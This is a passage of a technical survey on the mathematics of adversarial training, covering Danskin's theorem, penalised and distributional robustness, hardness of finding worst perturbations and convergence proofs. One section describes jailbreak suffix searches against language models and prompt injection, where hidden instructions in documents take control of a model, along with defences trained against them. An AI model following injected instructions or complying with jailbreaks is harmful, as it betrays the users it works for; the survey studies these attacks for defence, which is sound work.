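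- Lδθ limits how fast the δ-gradient changes as θ moves.
- Lδδ limits how fast the δ-gradient changes as δ moves.

The loss therefore curves upwards in δ at a rate of at most Lδδ. Sinha and colleagues scale the cost so that it curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, as ‖δ‖²/2 does. If γ > Lδδ, the penalised loss curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least γ − Lδδ. It is then strongly concave in δ, so gradient ascent quickly finds its only maximiser.

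A penalty that keeps the maximum finite does not always make φ_γ differentiable. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, every positive γ keeps the maximum finite, because the loss grows only linearly in δ while the penalty grows quadratically. Suppose w = 4, x = 2, the label is 1, and the penalty is γδ²/2 with γ = 1. The attacker does equally well by hardly moving the input or by moving it almost 4 units, across the decision boundary. The gradients in w at these two maximisers are about −0.0007 and 2, so φ_γ has a kink. Here Lδδ is w²/4 = 4, and any γ above 4 rules out such ties.

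Strong concavity also limits how far the maximiser can move. If θ moves a distance r, the δ-gradient at the old maximiser changes by at most Lδθ r. Since the δ-gradient falls at a rate of at least γ − Lδδ, the new maximiser is at most Lδθ r/(γ − Lδδ) away. The maximiser therefore varies continuously with θ and stays bounded when θ does, so the weaker condition that replaces compactness holds. Sinha and colleagues derive their compactness condition from smoothness in θ alone, which does not imply it, but this bound provides the missing step.

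φ_γ therefore has a Lipschitz gradient, with constant

Lφ = Lθθ + Lθδ Lδθ / (γ − Lδδ)

This provides a safe learning rate, which Danskin's theorem does not. If the maximisers are exact and the gradient is computed over the whole training set, a step with any learning rate η below 2/Lφ lowers the average penalised loss unless its gradient is already zero. For random batches, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T updates shrinks like 1/√T, apart from a term that does not shrink with T. Strong concavity keeps that term proportional to the attack's error.

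ReLU networks have no finite Lδδ. Two ReLU units can compute |δ|, so let g(θ, δ) = |δ| + θδ, with the cost δ²/2. At θ = 0 the attacker has two equally good choices, 1/γ and −1/γ. The penalised loss is (1 + |θ|)²/(2γ), which has a kink at zero. Raising γ shrinks the kink but never removes it. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no algorithm can always do it efficiently unless P = NP. They cite this result against the penalised problem too, although the lemma covers only the box. For these reasons they recommend smooth activations and use ELU, which equals exp(z) − 1 for negative z and z for positive z.

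Even with ELU, γ has to be large enough to make the penalised loss strongly concave. On MNIST, with γ set to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, the loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With half that γ, concavity failed for more than 10%. A large γ keeps perturbations small, so the theory covers only small perturbations. Networks trained this way did worse than PGD-trained ones under large attacks, especially attacks that limit the largest pixel change. Penalising the square of the largest pixel change instead would not extend the theory to these attacks, because that penalty has no curvature in the other pixels.

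### The distributional guarantee

The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues concerns whole distributions of images. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving images. Let P₀ be the distribution from which the training images come. If the loss never exceeds some fixed size, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−t) over the draw of the training set,

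sup { E_P[loss] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the training images + error term

for all θ, ρ and γ at once. The error term depends on t, shrinks as the training set grows, and gets larger for more complex networks.

If the cost is squared distance and ρ = 0.01, the attacker can move every image by 0.1 or move one image in a hundred by 1. The bound covers the average loss in both cases, so a low value does not prove that any particular image is safe. Sinha and colleagues warn that the error term may be too large for security applications, and they leave it out of their plots. The bound holds without the error term for a fixed set of test images, but evaluating it then requires the exact value of φ_γ, which gradient ascent is guaranteed to find only where the penalised loss is concave.

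Later work keeps the same restriction. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies the penalty to models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, and assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss.

### When the attacker chooses a distribution

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the attacker choose a probability distribution p over the box S for each image. The attacker maximises

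E_p[g(θ, δ)] + λH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy term, the attacker would put all the weight on the worst perturbations, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

The set of distributions on the compact box may not itself be compact. Dong and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between their densities. For δ between −1 and 1, a sequence of densities with ever narrower peaks near δ = 1 does not converge to any density in this distance, because the peaks grow without limit. If g = δ and λ = 0, these densities bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to 1, but no density gives an expected loss of exactly 1.

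Dong and colleagues therefore assume that the densities are bounded and equicontinuous, meaning that the same limit on how abruptly a density may vary applies to all of them. By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, such a set is compact if it is also closed. Danskin's theorem then applies with distributions in place of perturbations.

Their assumption does not include closedness, and their main example lacks it. In that example, δ = ε tanh(u), where u is Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation strictly inside fixed limits. Including the limits makes the set of allowed means and standard deviations compact, so Danskin's theorem can be applied to it directly.

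In a more flexible version, a neural network turns random noise into perturbations. Dong and colleagues could not prove that their assumption holds for this version and relied on experiments. Even without the proof, it kept 26.80% accuracy against six attacks combined on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255, close to the Gaussian version's 27.13% and above the 24.49% from PGD training.

If the attacker may use any density on S, compactness is unnecessary. The best density is then proportional to exp(g/λ), and the maximum is

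λ log ∫ exp(g(θ, δ)/λ) dδ

with the integral over S. For g = θδ and δ between −1 and 1, this is a smooth function of θ with slope zero at θ = 0, where the ordinary robust loss |θ| has a kink.

Using a distribution of perturbations also makes the measure-zero argument for ReLU networks more convincing. A single worst perturbation can lie on a kink at every θ, but a distribution with a density normally assigns the kinks zero probability, so the average loss usually has a gradient in θ. Dong and colleagues repeat the argument of Mądry and colleagues, and it suits the distributional method better than it suited the original one.

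### Singularities inside the model

Compactness of S is not enough for Danskin's theorem to apply if the loss is infinite or discontinuous somewhere in S. Programmers usually clip values or add a small constant to avoid this, and the theorem may then apply to the modified loss rather than the original.

Cross-entropy is infinite when the correct label has probability zero. In theory, softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Suppose that the probability of the correct label is (δ − θ)², with θ and δ between 0 and 1. The attacker sets δ = θ, and the robust loss is infinite for every θ. If the software clips probabilities, raising any below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, the robust loss is 13.8 for every θ. With 10⁻¹² it is 27.6. The clipped robust loss depends only on the constant, so its gradient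 is zero. But if an attack stops at δ = θ + 0.01, the gradient computed there is 200.

In a real network, clipping can remove the worst images from training. Once the attacker can push the probability of an image's correct label below the threshold, small changes in θ no longer affect the clipped robust loss for that image. The loss −log(p + c) avoids the kink at the threshold and stays bounded, as the guarantee of Sinha and colleagues requires, but it also weakens the correction for these images. For a softmax probability of 10⁻⁸ and c = 10⁻⁶, the size of the gradient with respect to the correct label's score shrinks from about 1 to 0.01.

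Normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation or a length, which may be zero. If two features differ by 2d, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns the larger into 1 and the smaller into −1. An attacker who can make the features equal can therefore reach a point where the output jumps. Software usually computes d/√(d² + c) instead. This function is smooth, so Danskin's theorem holds, but with the common choice c = 10⁻⁵, its slope at d = 0 is 316 and its largest second derivative is about 86,000. If this output were the loss and the attacker could shift d, Sinha and colleagues' method would need γ above 86,000. With γ that large, the attacker's best shift is smaller than 0.004.

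Square roots can also break the joint continuity of the gradient. *Geometry of Generalized Density Functional Theories* (2025), a work in mathematical physics, contains terms of the form √(A + Bs²), where B > 0 and A depends on the variable being optimised. The right-hand derivative in s at s = 0 is 0 if A is positive but √B if A is zero, so Danskin's theorem does not apply directly to these terms.

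The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is the loss that robust accuracy measures. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so trainers use cross-entropy instead. With three or more classes, the two losses can have different worst perturbations:

| Perturbation | Probability of the correct label | Other two labels | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
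| A | 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.916 | right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.799 | wrong |

An exact attack on cross-entropy returns A, which does not fool the network. Danskin's theorem would give the correct slope for cross-entropy, but the update would not use the perturbation that causes the error.

### Attack sets for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes one common kind as a search for a suffix that makes a chosen harmful answer as probable as possible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² suffixes of length 20. The set is finite and therefore compact, so a worst suffix exists, but nobody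 can check them all.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on text attacks to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model working for someone else. For each training example, an attacking model refines its text over up to 240 attempts, guided by a judge's scores. Under an attack with 800 attempts per task, the trained model followed the injected instructions in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. Part of this gain comes from a new training loss. Danskin's theorem does not justify the training update, because the text with the best score from the judge need not have the highest training loss, even among the 240 attempts.

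Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings instead of text, as Raina and colleagues did for text classifiers. In the version that Fu and Wang analyse, each token's embedding may move a Euclidean distance of at most ε. These perturbations form a compact set, which PGD can search. But this set differs from the set of text attacks, because a small ball around one embedding may contain no other token's embedding, and moving existing embeddings cannot add a suffix.

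Fu and Wang offer an explanation of why this training still helps against jailbreaks. They prove an upper bound on the loss under suffix attacks for a simplified, linear transformer trained on regression problems, and the bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. This is some evidence that the same mechanism operates in language models, but the proof does not cover them.

In their formulation, the attack also maximises a different quantity from the training loss. It maximises the log-probability of the harmful answer, while the training loss is that log-probability minus the log-probability of a safe answer. Suppose one perturbation gives the harmful and safe answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.01. The attack chooses the first, where the training loss is 0.22, although the loss at the second is 3.69. Even an exact attack may therefore not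 return the maximiser of the training loss, which Danskin's theorem requires.

A fixed radius may also be a weak constraint if training can change the embeddings. Let the score be a(bx + δ), where b produces the embedding, a is the next weight and |δ| ≤ ε. With x = 1 and ε = 0.3, the weights a = b = 1 give a worst score of 0.7. The weights a = 0.1 and b = 10 compute the same function of x, but their worst score is 0.97. Training can therefore lower the robust loss by stretching the embeddings, without making the model more robust to changes in the text. Fu and Wang's bound favours embedding matrices that stretch no direction too much or too little, and they add a penalty that encourages this.

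*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding attack and adds an adversary that reweights the training examples. The weights are finitely many nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, so they form a compact set, unlike the densities of Dong and colleagues. A penalty on the distance from equal weights makes the worst weighting unique. In that weighting, each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ controls how strongly high losses count. For τ = 1, two examples with losses 1 and 3 get weights of 12% and 88%.

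On Mistral-7B, the reweighting lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.12% to 20.63% for one training method, though Zhang and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests. The embedding attack is still approximate even though the weighting is unique, so the losses that determine the weights may be too low.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the embedding radius to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps, to reduce the number of settings to tune. An infinite radius can be disastrous in simple models. Fu and Wang cite a 2025 result by Anwar and colleagues that an attacker who can change a single example in the prompt by any amount can make a transformer predict anything.

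The models that Hu and colleagues trained, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are probably less exposed because they rescale their internal vectors before each layer. A one-dimensional analogue is g(θ, δ) = θδ/√(δ² + 1). No δ attains the supremum, |θ|, unless θ = 0, but g approaches a limit as δ goes to ∞ or −∞. Adding ±∞ to S, with these limits as the values of g there, makes S compact, and Danskin's theorem then applies. This method fails for sigmoid(θδ) because its limits jump as θ passes through zero.

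In practice, K steps of length at most α cannot move an embedding further than Kα. But a few steps of gradient ascent may not find the maximum over the ball of radius Kα, so the loss that training lowers depends on the attack's settings and is not the robust loss for any stated S.

Hu and colleagues train with a loss equal to the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of a refusal. This loss has no lower bound, because training can keep making the harmful answer less probable. The convergence theorem for inexact attacks, however, requires a finite minimum. Hu and colleagues also removed the loss thresholds of an earlier method because this improved robustness.

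Their theorem assumes that the absolute value of the robust loss never exceeds some M. It then limits the error from training on generated prompts instead of real ones to 2Md, where d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of prompt differ on average. A refusal of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.001, has a log-probability of −691. If M is 691 and d is 0.05, the bound is 69, which is too large to be useful.

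## Attacks that find only approximate or local maxima

Danskin's formula uses only perturbations that maximize the loss over all of S, but PGD at best returns a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby perturbations but perhaps not distant ones. The loss gradient at that local maximum may differ completely from the gradient of the robust loss φ, even if S is compact, the loss is smooth and the worst perturbation is unique.

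*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* contains an example in which a poor perturbation halts training. A network with one ReLU has a single training input, 0, with target 0. Its squared loss under attack is

g(θ, δ) = max(0, θδ)², with δ between −1 and 1.

Squaring removes the ReLU's kink, so Danskin's theorem applies. At θ = 1 the maximiser is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the θ-gradient is 2, so an update there lowers φ(θ) = θ². But at δ = 0 and at every negative δ, the loss, its slope in δ and its θ-gradient are all zero. PGD cannot move from these points because the slope is zero, and an attack that stops at one of them does not change θ. With a uniformly random start, half of all runs therefore produce no update, and an attack that always starts from the clean input, as FGSM does, never produces an update.

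### Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any perturbation in a box changes a ReLU network's predicted class. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time attack therefore fails in some cases where such a perturbation exists. Sinha and colleagues also give a hardness result for maximising the loss, which they credit essentially to earlier work by Katz and others.

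Finding an approximate maximum is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) has a similar theorem about the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of this size within a factor of 0.99 ln n for networks with n neurons.

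*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a network built from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list has at least one of its three conditions true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. If k of a clause's conditions are true, three of the ReLUs together add k/3 to the output, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. Each satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3, and each unsatisfied clause contributes 0. No input with values strictly between 0 and 1 gives a higher output than the best choice of zeros and ones, so maximising the output means satisfying as many clauses as possible.

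Soltanalian added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of such networks, and proved that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all the resulting networks, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. The corresponding gap in the network's output grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the noise is too small to close it. The hardness therefore does not depend on the exact weights, but the networks are still contrived before the noise is added, so the theorem does not establish that typical trained networks are hard to attack.

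Some of this literature also gives explicit lower bounds on running time, which need revising. Froese and colleagues concluded that checking every linear piece of the network is essentially the best possible method, but they assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true but are no longer proven. The NP-hardness results do not depend on it, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is still far from polynomial.

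Marro and Lombardi proved that choosing parameters from an allowed set so that a ReLU network is robust on a single input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Even a training algorithm with an instant, exact attack therefore could not always find such parameters in polynomial time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Attacks do much better on ordinary small networks than these theorems might suggest. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristic attacks on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used an exact solver to find the true distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The combined attacks overestimated this distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. However, seven attacks together are stronger than a single PGD run, and a good estimate of the distance does not guarantee a good θ-gradient.

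### The argument from a smaller set S′

In their appendix, Mądry and colleagues addressed the problem of local maxima by applying Danskin's theorem to a subset S′ of S in which the local maximum found by PGD is the global maximum. The update then follows a descent direction for the loss of an attacker restricted to S′, "thus making progress towards a robust model".

Even without ties within S′, which can defeat the corollary, lowering the restricted loss need not lower φ, because the restricted loss is only a lower bound on φ. Suppose that S contains two separate peaks, with losses 1 − θ and 1 + 2θ, and that training starts at θ = 0, where they are equal. If PGD always stops at the first peak, every update increases θ. By θ = 0.5, the loss over an S′ around that peak has fallen to 0.5, while the robust loss has risen to 2.

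S′ also changes during training, because it depends on where PGD stops, and hence on both θ and the random start. In the same example, let η = 0.1 and let PGD stop at the first peak, then the second, then the first again. θ moves from 0 to 0.1, then to −0.1, then back to 0, so the three updates make no net progress even though each one lowers the loss over its own S′.

The argument also works equally well for random noise or no perturbation, because S′ may be a single point, and any perturbation is the global maximum of the set that contains only itself. In that case, the argument shows only that a gradient step lowers the loss at the point where the trainer computed the gradient. Mądry and colleagues state this correctly when they write that the loss falls at "this particular adversarial examples", but they still need evidence that PGD's local maxima are nearly as high as the global one.

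### What 100,000 restarts can rule out

That evidence comes from their restart experiment, which used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD 100,000 times around each image, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and continued each run until the loss levelled off. Runs around the same image on the same network ended at similar losses, and these were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

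The experiment could miss a higher peak that few random starts lead to. If a random start leads to such a peak with probability p, all 100,000 runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is below 5% only if p is above about 0.00003. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a region that spans 99% of the allowed range of every pixel value fills only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box. If PGD climbed to a higher peak from every point in that region but from nowhere else, 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

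Attacks can also stop too early. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports how long two of AutoAttack's component attacks took to find their best point when allowed 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack's default step limits would mostly have ended the search before it reached that point, and even the longer limits may have been too short for some images. The timings do not show how much the extra steps increased the loss.

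Mądry and colleagues compared their focus on gradient-based attacks to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They expected that no gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima than PGD, and later results mostly support this. The 2017 method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD. But the argument from Danskin's theorem requires the right gradient in θ as well as nearly the right loss.

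### Similar losses with opposite gradients

The two-parameter example with robust loss max(2θ₁, −θ₁) + θ₂ shows that the loss is a poor guide to the gradient. Subtracting 1 − δ² from the loss leaves it unchanged at δ = 1 and δ = −1 but lowers it everywhere between them, so φ stays the same and both ends become local maxima when θ₁ is small.

At θ = (0.001, 0) the losses at the two ends are 0.002 and −0.001, and nearly half of all random starts lead PGD to the lower one, at δ = −1. These losses are so close that a histogram of the final losses would look tightly concentrated, but the θ₁-gradients are 2 at one end and −1 at the other. If PGD returns δ = −1, the update moves θ to (0.001 + η, −η), and the robust loss rises from 0.002 to 0.002 + η at every learning rate η. This happens even though the worst perturbation is unique and the attack missed the maximum loss by only 0.003.

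Moving θ₁ closer to zero makes the difference in loss arbitrarily small, but the θ₁-gradients still differ by 3. The attack's shortfall in loss therefore cannot by itself bound the gradient error. The convergence theorem for inexact attacks avoids this problem by bounding the Moreau envelope's gradient over a whole run, but the bound includes an error term that never vanishes.

### A bound under strong concavity

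A bound on the error of a single gradient is possible if the loss has only one peak and curves away from it fast enough. Let S be convex and let g be μ-strongly concave in δ. Write δ* for the maximiser and δ̂ for the perturbation that the attack returns, and let e = g(θ, δ*) − g(θ, δ̂) be the shortfall. Strong concavity gives

g(θ, δ̂) ≤ g(θ, δ*) + ∇δ g(θ, δ*) · (δ̂ − δ*) − (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖²

The middle term cannot be positive, because otherwise a small move from δ* towards δ̂ would raise the loss. Dropping it and rearranging gives

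‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2e/μ)

If the θ-gradient changes at a rate of at most L as δ moves, then

‖∇θ g(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ L√(2e/μ)

since Danskin's theorem makes ∇φ(θ) equal to the θ-gradient at δ*. The loss θδ − δ²/2 attains this bound. At θ = 1 the maximiser is δ = 1, and an attack that stops at 0.9 falls short by 0.005. With L = μ = 1 the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the error in the gradient. Halving the gradient error requires an attack with a quarter of the shortfall.

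The bound also gives a condition under which line 4 of the argument for adversarial training still holds. Let v be the gradient that the trainer uses. If the error is smaller than the length of v, then v has a positive dot product with ∇φ(θ), so −v is a descent direction.

However, Mądry and colleagues found in their own measurements that the loss is convex along the line segment between two local maxima. A strongly concave function would rise above the straight line between its end values, so one such segment is enough to refute the assumption of strong concavity. For ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, no measurement is needed, because the loss is convex in δ within each flat-sided piece of S, and a function cannot be both convex and strongly concave on the same piece.

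### Measuring how far the attack has converged

Computing the shortfall e requires knowing the maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a substitute that takes only one gradient:

c(δ̂) = max { (δ − δ̂) · ∇δ g(θ, δ̂) : δ ∈ S }

They call it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It is the most that the attacker could gain by moving within S if the loss kept its present slope. For a box that lets each pixel value move by ε, it equals

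c(δ̂) = ε‖∇δ g(θ, δ̂)‖₁ − δ̂ · ∇δ g(θ, δ̂)

Each pixel value contributes the size of its slope times its distance from the limit it should move towards. With ε = 0.3, a pixel value that has moved 0.2 towards its limit and has slope 2 is still 0.1 away, so it contributes 0.2. The measure is zero when every pixel value has either reached that limit or has slope zero.

If g is concave in δ, the loss never rises above its tangent, so the shortfall is at most c. Without concavity, c can be misleadingly small or large. In the squared-ReLU example, c is zero at δ = 0, where the loss is at its minimum. In the earlier network with score |δ − θ|, the exact maximiser lies on a kink, and backpropagation there gives c = 0.625 when θ = 0.25.

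The measure was still informative on real networks. Wang and colleagues attacked an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by c. Groups with lower c had higher loss and lower accuracy, and the relation was nearly linear. When they varied the step size used in training, the most robust networks had values of c closest to zero at the end of training, although the losses hardly differed between step sizes.

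### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem, under three assumptions:

- The θ-gradient of the loss is Lipschitz in θ and in δ, with constants Lθθ and Lθδ, and the δ-gradient is Lipschitz in θ, with constant Lδθ.
- The loss is μ-strongly concave in δ on S.
- The gradient on a random batch has variance at most σ² around the full gradient.

Let Φ be the average robust loss over the training images, and suppose that every attack achieves c ≤ C. With a suitable constant learning rate and a large enough number of updates T,

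(1/T) Σ E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LφΔ/T) + 2Lθδ²C/μ

where the sum runs over the T updates, Δ is the gap between the initial and smallest values of Φ, and Lφ = Lθθ + LθδLδθ/μ. The proof resembles the derivation above. Strong concavity and c ≤ C put δ̂ within √(C/μ) of the maximiser, so the gradient error is at most Lθδ√(C/μ). Its square produces the last term, which more training cannot reduce.

The paper acknowledges that ReLU and max-pooling violate the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, but the new assumptions are no easier to meet. The first requires the loss to have a Lipschitz gradient, which no function with a kink can have. Wang and colleagues support it by citing studies showing that the loss of very wide ReLU networks is "semi-smooth", but this is a weaker property. It also concerns changes in the weights, whereas the assumption requires smoothness in the perturbation too.

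To justify assuming strong concavity, Wang and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who obtained it by subtracting a large penalty from a smooth loss. Wang and colleagues train with a fixed box and no penalty, so that argument does not apply, and the assumption is false for the ReLU networks they discuss. The theorem is correct but applies to other losses. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, nevertheless reused the smoothness assumption and its justification to claim convergence for networks that combine several standard building blocks. They also concede that Danskin's assumptions fail, then suggest that a guarantee is still possible because training computes only approximate maximisers. However, an inexact attack adds an error to the analysis and does not remove the kinks in the loss.

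### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

The training method that goes with the theorem deliberately begins with weak attacks. PGD stops perturbing an image once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases linearly to zero shortly before the end of training. Wang and colleagues had noticed that PGD converged most easily early in training. They had also found that using FGSM for the first 20 passes through the data made the final network more robust and raised the share of perturbations late in training with c below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%.

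They compared this dynamic method with ordinary PGD training and with a curriculum that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. C&W in the table is an attack that uses a different loss from cross-entropy:

| Network and training on CIFAR-10 (accuracy in %) | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, PGD | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers, curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
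| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide network, PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide network, curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wide network, dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The dynamic method gained two to three points under PGD but less than one under C&W. The figures for the wide PGD network come from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gain in that comparison.

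The theorem does not explain these results. Its bound improves as C shrinks, which implies that the most accurate attack is best from the first update onwards, but in the experiments weak attacks worked better at the start. The late attacks were also not close to the zero threshold, as most of the perturbations in the FGSM-first experiment still had c above 0.1.

### When a one-step attack stops working

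Training with FGSM throughout is the extreme case of an inexact attack. Mądry and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

| Network | Trained on | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
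| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

The networks trained on FGSM did slightly worse against PGD than networks with no adversarial training. They also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of perturbations, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

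Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the sudden version of this failure, catastrophic overfitting, in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. Between two consecutive checkpoints, saved 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the direction of the training attack was now unrelated to the damaging one.

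Pan also interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. After the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The weakness of the S′ argument therefore appears in a real network, where the loss that training lowers can stay almost constant while the robust loss changes greatly. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to move the weights back.

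That explains why a network does not recover, but not why it leaves the robust region. Random drift alone is not enough to explain the departure, since Pan found that plain FGSM training drifts with a consistent bias. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that produces a chosen answer. This would fit the 2017 networks' unusually high accuracy on FGSM images.

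Most remedies change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) groups them into random starts, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan instead checks the network with ten-step PGD after every pass and resets the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped. Pan combined the resets with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. No run collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 reached 50.45%. Without the resets, half the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. The resets failed with plain FGSM training because the running average drifted too.

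The check needs a strong enough attack. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step version of PGD rose to 86%.

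## Convergence proofs for particular networks, and certificates

Under weak convexity, training reaches a nearly stationary point, but this does not bound the robust loss there. One can prove more about where training ends by restricting the network, the data or the attack, without assuming that any single update lowers the robust loss.

### Very wide networks

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) analysed ReLU networks with a very large number m of units in each hidden layer. They froze the first and last layers at their random starting values, trained the layers in between, and projected the weights back into a small ball around the starting point after each update. The images are unit vectors, and the attack may be any rule that returns an allowed perturbation.

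If the network is wide enough, its output inside the ball is almost linear in the weights. The loss at a fixed perturbation is then almost convex in the weights, and the distance argument for convex functions works even though the attack changes the perturbations at every update. Write θₜ for the weights at update t, and Lₜ for the average training loss when the perturbations from that update stay fixed. For any weights z in the ball,

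average of Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ average of Lₜ(z) + τ ≤ Φ(z) + τ

where the averages run over the updates, Φ is the average robust loss on the training images and τ is a tolerance. The second inequality holds because perturbations aimed at θₜ can do no more harm to z than the worst perturbations for z. At some update, therefore, the loss under the training attack is within τ of the lowest robust loss in the ball. The width this requires is proportional to H¹⁶/τ⁷ for a network with H layers, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536.

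The left-hand side is the loss under the attack used in training, and this loss may be far below the robust loss. For example, the theorem holds for an "attack" that returns the clean image. In that case it guarantees only that ordinary training brings the clean loss down to about the best robust loss in the ball, which is not evidence of robustness.

The right-hand side may also be large, because the ball may contain no robust network. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues drop the projection and assume that a robust classifier exists among the functions that such networks can approximate near their starting point. For one activation, the square of ReLU, their proof does not need this assumption, but the width grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

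Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential growth for two-layer networks with ordinary ReLU units and no projection. They construct a robust function by adding up one term for each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The term is yᵢ times a polynomial in xᵢ · x that is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near the other training images. They then show that a wide network can approximate this function without moving far from its starting weights. If the attack is exact, the theorem bounds the true robust loss on the training images.

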